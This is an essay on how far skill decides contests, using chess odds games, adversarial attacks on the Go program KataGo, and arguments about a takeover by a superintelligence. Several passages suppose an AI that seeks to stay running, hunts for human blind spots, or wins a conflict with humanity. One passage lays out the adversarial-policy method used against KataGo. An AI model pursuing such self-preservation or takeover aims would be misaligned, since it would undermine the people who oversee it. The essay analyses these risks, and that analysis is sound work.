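When neither side has a handicap, the Elo formula gives an amateur almost no chance against a chess engine. titotal, an amateur with an estimated Elo rating of about 1,100, calculated his chances against Stockfish 14, which he put at 3,549. His expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(3549-1100)/400}} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or one point in about 1.3 million games. Against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, whose rating he gave as 2,853, he could expect one point in about 24,000.

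Carlsen would do badly against an engine too. His peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any human has reached, as Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Against an engine rated 3,700, he would score about one point in 110 games. But the rating gap between Carlsen and titotal is more than twice the gap between the engine and Carlsen.

### How far to trust these numbers

Nobody has tested a figure like one in 1.3 million, which comes from extrapolating the formula. Playing nonstop at ten minutes a game, titotal would need about 25 years to play that many games. A gap of 2,449 points is a little over six steps of 400, and the formula multiplies the odds by ten at each step. If it multiplied them by eight, his expected score would be about one in 340,000, and if it multiplied them by twelve, the score would be about one in 4 million.

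The engines' ratings are also uncertain, because they come mostly from games against other engines. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 18, which came out in January 2026, three different ratings depending on how long the games last. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports two more, from variants of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. Carlsen's expected score against the same program changes by a factor of more than twenty from one list to another:

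| Rating list | Stockfish 18 | Expected score for a player at 2,882 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index, shortest games | 3,553 | 1 in 49 |
| Computer Chess Index, longest games | 3,665 | 1 in 92 |
| Banks, variant "Chess324" | 3,829 | 1 in 234 |
| Banks, variant "FRC" | 4,093 | 1 in 1,066 |

The variant ratings aren't really on the same scale as Carlsen's, though the numbers alone don't show this. Stockfish 19, the current version, is up to 44 points above version 18, according to the project's announcement.

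At rating gaps this large, factors the formula leaves out may matter more than the formula itself. titotal joked that his real chance against Carlsen would depend on whether Carlsen was drunk. He thought his chance against Stockfish was probably much lower than one in 1.3 million, and about equal to his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

Carlsen's chance of winning a game is even lower than his expected score implies, because a draw also earns half a point. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* suggests that his one point would almost certainly come from two draws, which would put his chance of winning a game far below one in 110.

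Draws are very common between engines. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a January 2026 build of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other engines, winning 8,937, drawing 16,705 and losing 1,358. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Stockfish lost only 5% of the games but failed to win about two thirds of them. How good that record is depends on what each side needs. A draw is as good as a win for humanity if it only has to prevent an AI takeover, but a draw may be all the AI needs if it only wants to keep running.

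### Why skill decides chess

Several features of chess leave little room for anything except skill, and a conflict between humans and an AI would share few of them.

| Feature of chess | How it helps the better player | Would a conflict with an AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal forces | The weaker player has no extra pieces to make up for bad moves | No. Humans would start with nearly all the resources |
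| Full information | Both players see the whole board, so calculation pays | No. Both sides could hide things, and humans might not know that there was a contest |
| No dice | Bad luck can't ruin a good plan | No. Accidents and breakdowns happen to everybody |
| Many decisions | Small advantages accumulate | Probably, unless one side could end the conflict quickly |
| Fixed rules | What worked in past games still works | No. Either side could invent weapons or software, and governments could change laws |
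| At most one winner | Neither player gains by making a deal | Not necessarily. The sides might compromise, or both might lose |
| No outside help | The weaker player can't borrow a better player's moves | No. Both sides could recruit people, governments and other AI systems |

These differences don't all favour humans. titotal thinks that secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. That is plausible for strategies and technology, since a better thinker gains more from having more options. It's less clear for secrets, because a weaker side can keep them too. For example, an AI can't plan around a backup switch it doesn't know about. titotal also points out that humans might defeat a more intelligent, uncooperative AI with outside help from a less intelligent, cooperative one.

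A small advantage matters more when a contest involves many decisions. Suppose the better side has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of independent rounds, and whoever wins more rounds wins overall. With a single round, its chance is 55%. With 101 rounds it is about 84%, and with 1,001 rounds about 99.9%. A chess game also gives the better player many chances to gain a little, although its moves aren't independent rounds, and one blunder can undo forty good moves. A long struggle for money and influence might offer many such chances too. If the AI's operators could cut its power in the first hour, a small advantage would have no time to grow.

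Chess players must also take turns. An AI that thought much faster than people might act many times before they responded once, so in this respect the chess comparison understates what the AI could do.

### A champion with blind spots

Stockfish beats every human, but it doesn't evaluate every position better than humans do. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a position in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but can't use them. Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move make a draw, so the position is a draw, and a human who has just learnt the game can see this. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move limit.

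Players call this kind of defence a fortress. The post's author found another while solving a chess puzzle with a friend. They rejected one line of play because it ended in a fortress, and the engine marked their answer wrong. When they stepped through the engine's preferred moves, its evaluation changed to a draw. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more heavily on a neural network, does no better on such positions.

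The author concludes that an AI could win a fight for control of the future without being better than humans at everything. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that AI systems can't be dangerous because they still fail at some puzzle. Carlsen can recognise a fortress, but this rarely helps him against Stockfish, because he first has to get one onto the board.

A commenter explained that the flaw remains because every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of games between versions of the program, and code for detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter didn't think it would be hard to build a slightly weaker version without the flaw. The developers therefore select for good average results against a very similar opponent, and a weakness which that opponent never exploits barely affects the test results. It starts to matter when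 somebody finds a way to force the game toward it.

### How an amateur beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers searched Go programs for the kind of bug that titotal imagined finding by chance. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and programs have improved a lot since then.

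In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check what KataGo would play in any position but had no access to KataGo's internal network. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

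The adversary first learned to exploit the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass when the game would end in the adversary's favour. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained again. The adversary then learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary slowly surrounded and captured. KataGo's network rated such rings as almost indestructible. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

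The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. When KataGo simulated 4,096 moves before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. At ten million simulated moves, which would take KataGo more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

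The adversary is otherwise terrible at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo can't represent this cycle because it ranks players by a single number. Anyone who predicted the adversary's chances against KataGo from its results against humans would have been very wrong.

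A person can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest then available on the Go server KGS. He won 14 games out of 15. He also won a game in which the bot started with nine extra stones, a handicap with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

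Other strong Go programs have the same flaw as KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that Go enthusiasts have used the ring attack against several of them, including Sai and Fine Art. Without further training, the adversary also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, where the best humans would struggle to win 1%.

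As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had used either attack before, though many people had played against KataGo since its release in 2019. Pelrine needed another program to find the ring attack. The rules of chess forbid such outside help during a game, but humans in a conflict with an AI could have it.

### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version, even though that version was now simulating 4,096 moves per turn.

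As the developers added positions, the researchers kept training new attackers. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attacker beat the December 2023 version 65% of the time at 4,096 simulated moves and 27% of the time at 65,536. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 simulated moves.

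Tseng and colleagues tested two more ambitious defences. In one, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender handled all the earlier attackers well, but the last attacker beat it in 42% of games when the defender simulated 65,536 moves. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender simulated 512 moves but only 4% when it simulated 4,096, so the training had made attacks much harder.

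For the other defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old type might learn to judge groups of stones from local features, which would fail on large rings. But the new program had the same weakness and lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any single fixed attack, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. No result published since then appears to show a strong Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

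### Average and reliable superiority

Without a trick, even the best human Go player now needs a head start against the top programs. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap was necessary because humans can no longer compete with these programs. A report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the two stones at about 17 points.

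Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had twenty seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He played soundly and avoided fights, which gave KataGo few chances to catch up. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by playing well, whereas Pelrine had given nine stones to a KataGo bot and won. Knowing about the flaw clearly helped more than being the best player in the world, although we can't simply add the two handicaps because the programs and settings differed.

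A rating measures average superiority, which is how well a player does against the usual opponents. Reliable superiority means winning against any opponent, including one who has prepared to exploit the player's weaknesses. The Go program KataGo was superior on average but not reliably, and its record against professionals did not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, but they acknowledge that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable.

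This matters most for the stronger versions of the claim. If a superintelligence were better than humans at nearly everything on average, we would have reason to expect it to win most contests. We would also need reason to think that people couldn't exploit a blind spot before we could be 99% sure it would win, and a high average score doesn't give us that reason.

But the researchers had advantages that humanity might lack. Their copy of KataGo was frozen, so it did not learn from its defeats, and they could practise against it as often as they liked without being harmed by losing. In a real conflict, the AI might change its behaviour after the first attack, and people might not get a second attempt. An AI could also search for human blind spots, although, unlike the researchers, it would have no frozen copy of its opponent to practise on.

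People come closest to the Go researchers' position before an AI is released, while its developers can still run copies of it and test them repeatedly. The developers can also examine the inside of the network, which the Go researchers didn't let their adversary do. A weakness they find at this stage would help in a later conflict only if the AI still had it.

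## Chess with pieces removed from the stronger side

An ordinary amateur can beat the chess engine Stockfish if it starts without its queen. In 2023 titotal played a series of games against Stockfish 14 to find out how much extra material would make up for being rated roughly 2,450 points lower. He used the board editor on Lichess, a free chess website, to remove pieces from the engine's side, and he set the engine to its strongest level, where it calculated for one second per move.

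titotal won nine of ten games against Stockfish without its queen, and lost the other because he blundered his own queen. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, he won two games and lost two. Removing a rook helped him much less, although a rook is usually counted as only one point less than two bishops. He lost about 20 games in a row before he drew one, and needed about 30 more before he won. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, he lost every game.

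titotal won by being careful. He left no piece unprotected, avoided complicated tactics and exchanged pieces whenever he could. At queen odds he began with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, he had 27 points against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. This rarely worked at rook odds, because the extra rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time he could use it, the engine had usually won back most of the difference.

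The Elo formula for odds games turns these results into rating points. If Stockfish has rating $R_A$, titotal has rating $R_B$, and titotal's score is $E_B$, then the handicap cost Stockfish

$$h = R_A - R_B + 400\log_{10}\frac{E_B}{1-E_B}.$$

| Missing from Stockfish | titotal's approximate score | Cost to Stockfish in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 90% | 2,830 |
| Two bishops | 50% | 2,450 |
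| Rook | 2% | 1,770 |

These figures are very rough. Two wins in four games, for example, are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

titotal used the experiment against Miles's argument. Anyone who thinks a clever enough player will always find a plan, he wrote, should also think it obvious that Stockfish would beat him without a queen, and it didn't. He concluded that with a large enough disadvantage in resources, no amount of intelligence is enough to win. But he didn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in a conflict with an AI. He thought it would have to be much more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

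### Why Stockfish is bad at odds games

The experiment is flawed because nobody built Stockfish for such positions. It looks for the move that does best against the best possible reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so it picks whichever leaves it least far behind. If even one reply refutes a trap, Stockfish will pass over the trap, though nearly every amateur would fall into it, because it chooses moves as if the amateur will find that reply. Its developers had little reason to change this, since their test games start with all the pieces on the board.

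titotal half noticed the problem himself. He remarked that a human grandmaster might do better than the engine at rook odds, by deliberately choosing positions that he would find difficult.

His post also contains evidence of how badly Stockfish was playing. It quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster rated about 2,400 who has played many odds games with his students. Kaufman estimated that he breaks even when he gives a knight to a player rated about 1,800. An 1,800 player can probably give a knight to a 1,400, a 1,400 to an 1,100, and an 1,100 to a 900. The knight might be worth only 50 rating points for an average eight-year-old. It is worth less among weak players because they often blunder whole pieces, so an early lead of one piece seldom lasts.

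If handicaps roughly add up, Kaufman plays like a 1,400-rated player without two knights and like an 1,100 without three minor pieces. So he should be the favourite against titotal even after giving up two bishops. Stockfish is more than 1,100 points stronger than Kaufman at ordinary chess, but it only broke even. Although there were very few games, this suggests that the engine wasn't using most of its advantage.

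### Programs built for the handicap

Volunteers working with the engine Leela Chess Zero set out to build programs that could play these games properly. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced the first that November. The program used one of the engine's ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which made it calculate as though its own rating were 3,300 and its opponent's 2,800. The developers expected it to play at about a 2,600 level in games with five minutes per side.

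The developers then trained networks specially for these games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another contributor, Kolby Mcgowan, describe how this works. A Leela network plays with a piece missing against a network that imitates human play, such as Maia, which learned from human games. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns how a strong player should play for one side and how humans play for the other. It can then look for moves that humans tend to answer badly. The developers used 100,000 to 500,000 games for each network, and kept the number that low by starting from a network that already played very well.

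A third improvement changed how the program looks ahead. Leela explores a tree of possible continuations, spending more visits on moves that have turned out well so far. If a reply by the opponent turns out to be a mistake, later visits avoid it, and the search comes closer and closer to assuming perfect play by both sides. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, treats the two sides differently. The program searches its own moves as usual. For each position in which the opponent is to move, it records which replies the search chose during the first $N$ visits, and then stops updating. From then on it picks reply $a$ with probability

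$$P(a) = \frac{N(a)}{N},$$

where $N(a)$ is how many of those first visits went to reply $a$.

Suppose $N$ is 10, and in the first ten visits the opponent captures a pawn seven times and retreats three times. Deeper calculation then shows that the capture loses a rook. An ordinary search would drop the capture and rate the trap as ineffective. Joshi's search still gives the capture a 70% chance, so the trap still looks attractive.

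Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, the program played worse when it calculated further ahead, because it came closer to assuming that its opponent would reply perfectly. So the principle that more skill never hurts can fail if we count deeper calculation as skill. Joshi's change added about 150 rating points against humans online.

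The programs also avoid exchanges, the opposite of titotal's method. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, writes that playing the best moves matters much less in odds games than creating and keeping tension. The program often has to make its position even worse, perhaps by giving up two more pawns, to have a chance of winning.

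All this depends on a good model of human players, which the developers don't always have. In July 2025 they tried a new network at queen odds because it had done well against other programs. Within a day, many weak players who had never beaten the old version were winning. The team put the old network back, and Kaufman (2025) admitted in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that they didn't really understand what had gone wrong. One regular opponent had noticed that the new network readily accepted exchanges. An AI that practised against simulated people before a conflict with real ones could make the same kind of mistake.

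### Results against strong players

The grandmaster David Navara beat the first version at knight odds in March 2024, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. That December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, played a version with a specially trained network. He won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

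*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match with somewhat longer games (15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds per move). The program played without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier engine at that speed, Komodo Dragon, had won three of 21 games against grandmasters.

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played the programs at three different handicaps. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, in which players have about a minute each for the whole game. At knight odds in blitz, with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, he won one game, drew two and lost 13. That was better than the 4% that players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 earlier games, without a win, according to Kaufman in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds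 match!* At rook odds in blitz, Nakamura won two, drew five and lost seven. He was surprised to lose, because he had expected the extra rook to help him more.

Most of these games were fast, and most took place online. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the strictest test, held at the Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025. Nineteen players took part, generally on real boards, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The organisers paid prizes for wins and draws so everybody would take the games seriously, and could make sure nobody consulted a computer. The program played at blitz speed on two home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once.

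In the 31 games at rook odds, the program won 18, drew eight and lost five. That is a score of 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, so by the Elo formula it performed at

$$2166 + 400\log_{10}\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 2321.$$

Playing with pieces removed, the engine performed at a rating of 2,417 against the titled players, who were the stronger ones. A human needs a rating of 2,300 to become a FIDE Master, the title two steps below grandmaster. The engine's true figure may be a little higher, because many of the players were teenagers or in their early twenties, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength.

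If the Leela program's ordinary strength is about 3,300, the figure its developers entered for it in 2023, then playing without a rook lowered its rating by about 1,000 points in Jerusalem. In the games against titotal, the missing rook lowered Stockfish's rating by about 1,770 points. By Kaufman's reasoning, the loss should have been larger in Jerusalem, because the players there were far stronger than titotal. It was much smaller, most likely because the Leela program was much better than Stockfish at playing without a rook.

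The results in blitz are more extreme. Between February and December 2025, the rook-odds program played 59 games against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost nine, a performance rating of 2,909.

Early in 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore the program over 30 consecutive games at "queen for knight" odds, in which the program gives up its queen and the human gives up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in 300 games when players had three minutes each with no added time per move, so Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong then beat it by 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day. Four other grandmasters tried and failed, one of them at both time controls.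 The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25.

Some participants found it fairly easy to draw, because the program would repeat moves when it was still far behind. A draw didn't help them win the prize, though.

On 21 March 2026, Kaufman opened a second challenge at odds of two knights, with three minutes per player. The prize would go to the first player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses. Kaufman expected the winner to be someone who had been rated above 2,700 or was that strong at blitz. The project doesn't seem to have announced a winner.

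### Why more time helps the human

In an odds game, the human starts with a winning position, so the program can win only if the human makes mistakes. The human makes fewer mistakes with more time. The program gains little from a slower game, because its developers limit how many positions it examines and it moves almost at once.

Thinking time has a large effect on the results. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, the 2024 knight-odds program won 178 bullet games, drew two and lost none against strong players, but its performance rating was only about 2,630 when they had at least five minutes. At rook odds, its performance ratings in blitz and in Jerusalem differed by almost 600 points.

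Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, complained that blitz results prove nothing because people make dumb errors at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a 2,200-rated player with half an hour. He advised subtracting several hundred rating points from the program's blitz performance to estimate its strength in long games. His answer seems fair, and it means that headlines about programs beating grandmasters while playing without a rook should state the time control.

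Even with plenty of time, the margin for error is small. Lichess gives players an accuracy score based on how closely their moves match Stockfish's choices. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. The program usually won by complicating the position until its opponent overlooked something and the game became close, and then exploiting smaller errors.

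If people discovered a hostile AI early, while they still had most of the resources, and could take their time over each decision, they would be like a player with plenty of time on the clock. If the AI could force them to decide within minutes, they would be closer to Nakamura in his blitz games. But a long contest could also favour the AI by giving it time to gather resources, a possibility that chess leaves out.

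### What a missing piece is worth

The usual piece values are a poor guide to odds games. Kaufman says those are values for the endgame, when few pieces are left. From the results of the Leela programs, he estimates what the pieces are worth at the start:

| Missing piece | Usual value | Kaufman's estimate at the start of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4 |
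| Queen | 9 | 8 |

Kaufman's estimates explain the oddest feature of titotal's results. Two bishops are worth about seven points and a rook about four, where one point is the value of the pawn in front of the king's bishop. The gap between those handicaps is therefore much larger than it is under the usual count.

How many rating points a piece is worth depends on who is playing and how fast. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimated that one point of material is worth roughly 70 rating points, using piece values in which a rook is worth 1.6 points more than a knight. Removing a rook instead of a knight should then lower the rating of a fair opponent by about 110 points. After Jerusalem, the developers estimated that a fair opponent in long games would be rated about 2,600 at knight odds and 2,400 at rook odds, a difference of 200 points.

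titotal's own childhood shows how much the players' skill matters. His father, a strong tournament player, used to beat him at queen odds, while Stockfish can't do so now that he is an adult. The father was far weaker than Stockfish, but the child kept giving pieces away. titotal concludes that people need enough knowledge of a game to make use of their extra resources.

This makes the chess results harder to apply to a conflict with an AI. Humanity would start with nearly all the soldiers, money and computers, but their value depends on how well people use them. This advantage would help a great deal if people used it as well as grandmasters use an extra rook, but they would lose much of it through blunders if they used it like eight-year-olds. No one has fought a superintelligence before, so we have little idea from experience which comparison is better.

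### Who plays the public games

By December 2025 people had played over a million games against the Leela odds programs on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. The players choose how often to play and at what handicap, so the games are not an ideal source of statistics, despite their number.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs the results of thousands of these games by handicap and by the human player's rating. The author suspects that the results overstate the program's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred rating points. Once people win regularly, they stop playing or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Players also tend to copy the program's speed and move faster than they should. A reader added that people may resign early because the games don't affect their rating and the program always accepts another game.

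When players stop after their first win against the program, their combined win rate can be far below the average of their individual chances. Suppose two players have the same rating, but one would win half of all odds games against the program and the other 2%. If both play until they win once, the better one plays two games on average and the other plays 50. Together they win two games out of 52, or about 4%, although the average of their chances is 26%. The combined rate is low because the player who is worse at odds games plays most of the games.

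The real records contain people like this. Kaufman, in *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"*, mentions a player rated 2,008 who lost 110 games in a row. Another player won one game, drew four and lost 216 at knight odds, according to *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024). One enthusiast reported winning two of 9,089 games at queen odds, the second against the faulty network of July 2025. Another user played more than a thousand games, which produced a visible spike in one of the graphs.

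The Jerusalem results largely avoid the problem because each person played two games. The organisers did move the two first-round winners to knight odds for the second round, where both lost. This removed two promising opponents from the rook-odds games, but even if both had won again at rook odds, the program's score in those games would have fallen only from 71% to 67%.

### How far the limit moved

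Within about two years, titotal's games had proved a poor measure of what a superior player can do without a queen. In July 2025 the queen-odds program won three of four blitz games against Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world, as Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025). Ehlvest said he had moved too fast. Kaufman, then 78, wrote that December that he generally lost at queen odds in blitz but generally won when he had more time.

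Stockfish's defeats set no upper limit on what a better agent could do. The new programs didn't need to be better at ordinary chess, because most of the gain came from teaching an existing engine which mistakes people make. titotal had measured the value of a queen against an opponent that had not been told he was an amateur, whereas a superintelligence would presumably know a lot about the people opposing it.

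But his general conclusion still holds. Graham Laight, a member of the same chess forum as Kaufman, points out that with good play the human wins at queen-for-knight odds, so the program can't win or even draw unless the human blunders. A smarter program can make blunders more likely, but each missing piece leaves it fewer ways to do so. In Jerusalem the program played five games without either knight. It won one, drew three and lost one, and its performance rating was only 1,743. A computer crash spoiled one of the draws, and some of its opponents were probably better than their ratings. The developers therefore suspect that the fair level is nearer 2,000, which is still well below a master's rating.

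The developers now offer handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks, because many casual players lose even at queen odds. They estimate that a one-knight handicap is enough for a strong grandmaster with 90 minutes on the clock.

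## Contests where chance, hidden information and time limit skill

A superior chess player who starts with missing pieces can lose for lack of resources. In some other contests, more skill eventually stops helping even when both sides start equal. At noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the smartest agent imaginable could do no better than draw against a careful child who has learned to complete a line when possible, block the opponent's line when necessary, and never let the opponent threaten two lines at once.

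Headroom is how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at a task, and noughts and crosses has none. The claim that a much smarter agent would get what it wants requires headroom in the tasks that would decide a conflict. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls how much there is an open question and guesses that there is a lot.

A smarter agent may have little room to improve on a task because people already do it nearly as well as possible. Grace's example is the fork, which she puts at 95% of its potential. But it's hard to judge how much room is left before anyone has done better. Before chess engines overtook the champions, nobody could have known from human games that a player hundreds of rating points better was possible.

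Missing information limits skill differently. If a combination lock has a million settings and gives no hint when a guess is close, a genius needs as many guesses as anybody else. But the genius might instead watch the owner open it, or cut the shackle. Whether the lock protects what is inside therefore depends on what an intruder can do besides guess.

In chaotic systems, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose the error in a weather forecast starts at $e_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches $E$. It is then useful for

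$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error buys only two more days. Cutting it to a thousandth buys about 20. Most of that improvement would have to come from better instruments, which thinking alone doesn't supply.

Experiments also take time. Imagine a ten-year project to develop a drug, with two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for trials. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would finish in eight years and a day. In general, if a fraction $w$ of the work is waiting and the AI does the rest $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

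$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/k},$$

which can never exceed $1/w$, or 1.25 in this case. A better researcher might also need fewer trials, or find a way to run them side by side, which would reduce $w$ itself. Grace imagines a future in which science becomes "lightning fast" only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she doesn't expect medicine to be such a field.

She expects more room for useful improvement in competitive tasks, where a player only has to be better than the opponent, so further improvement remains valuable. But she adds that this may produce nothing if both sides improve. In her example, an AI prosecutor and an AI defence attorney are both extremely skilled, and the verdicts don't change.

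### Hoel's unwinnable games

In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued from limits like these that a superintelligence couldn't conquer the world. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on, then describes games he thinks it would lose.

In the first game, the AI plays chess with only its king and pawns. Hoel says that even out of practice, he could beat it by trading pieces until it had nothing left.

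The second is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather minerals, build bases and fight in real time, and see only what is near their own units. Hoel concedes that the AI would win from an equal start. But he thinks that if it started 30 seconds late, great human players would probably beat it consistently. Even if it thought a hundred times faster than they do, its factories wouldn't build any faster.

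Hoel calls the third game Conquer the World. A lone agent has to take over every nation on Earth without dying, and Hoel compares the agent to a StarCraft player who has one worker on a map that the opponent's bases already cover. He argues that no strategy wins this game consistently, because the world is chaotic, data are scarce and there isn't always a clever shortcut. He doubts that an agent could conquer humanity if it couldn't predict next week's weather.

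The argument from the three games is right that we judge how much intelligence matters from contests that hold everything else equal, and that those contests exaggerate its importance in a world where other things vary.

Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns, which are worth eight points against 39. But that is a far larger handicap than a queen, and later results in odds games show how badly people can misjudge the handicap a stronger player can overcome. The 30-second delay is his untested guess. The outcome of the third game depends almost entirely on the starting position, which gives the AI one worker when a real AI might run many copies, and makes humanity a single player who already knows that the worker is an enemy.

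One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective remarked that the argument depends heavily on the word "consistently". The reader noted that Alexander and Genghis Khan came close to conquering the world they knew, though both started as princes. If no strategy wins consistently, then it is false that a much smarter AI would almost certainly win, or that it would win from any starting position, but it could still have a realistic chance of winning.

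The same reader thought an AI would prefer a different game, "Stay Alive", which is much easier and less risky. An AI that only wanted a safe niche could get it without playing Conquer the World.

### The horizon argument

In 2022, Barak and Edelman made a more careful argument from unpredictability in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking and parts of science, but argue that it would gain much less from superior long-term strategy.

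They argue that the value of skill depends on how far ahead one is forecasting. An expert's forecast of tomorrow's rain might be right 95% of the time, while someone who knows only how often it rains at that time of year might be right 70% of the time. For a day six weeks away, both might be right 70% of the time. Prediction gets harder as forecasts reach further ahead, and at first this favors forecasters with better models and more data. Past some point, no method beats a simple rule of thumb, such as how often it rains at that time of year, which a mediocre forecaster can use as well as a brilliant one.

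The psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to focus on questions in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, where effort helps most. These fall between "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which even fancy statistics can't. Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to be greatest in this zone too.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. People can test an AI engineer's design on its merits. An AI executive with superhuman foresight, however, might recommend the equivalent of a queen sacrifice, a plan that looks terrible for years and makes sense only through a vast tree of moves and replies. That tree is fixed in chess, but in business a new law or a rival's merger can cut off the branch the plan depended on. Barak and Edelman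 therefore doubt that the AI firm would have much of an edge over the human-led one, whose staff also have AI tools. They cite the modest test scores of Swedish executives and politicians as further evidence.

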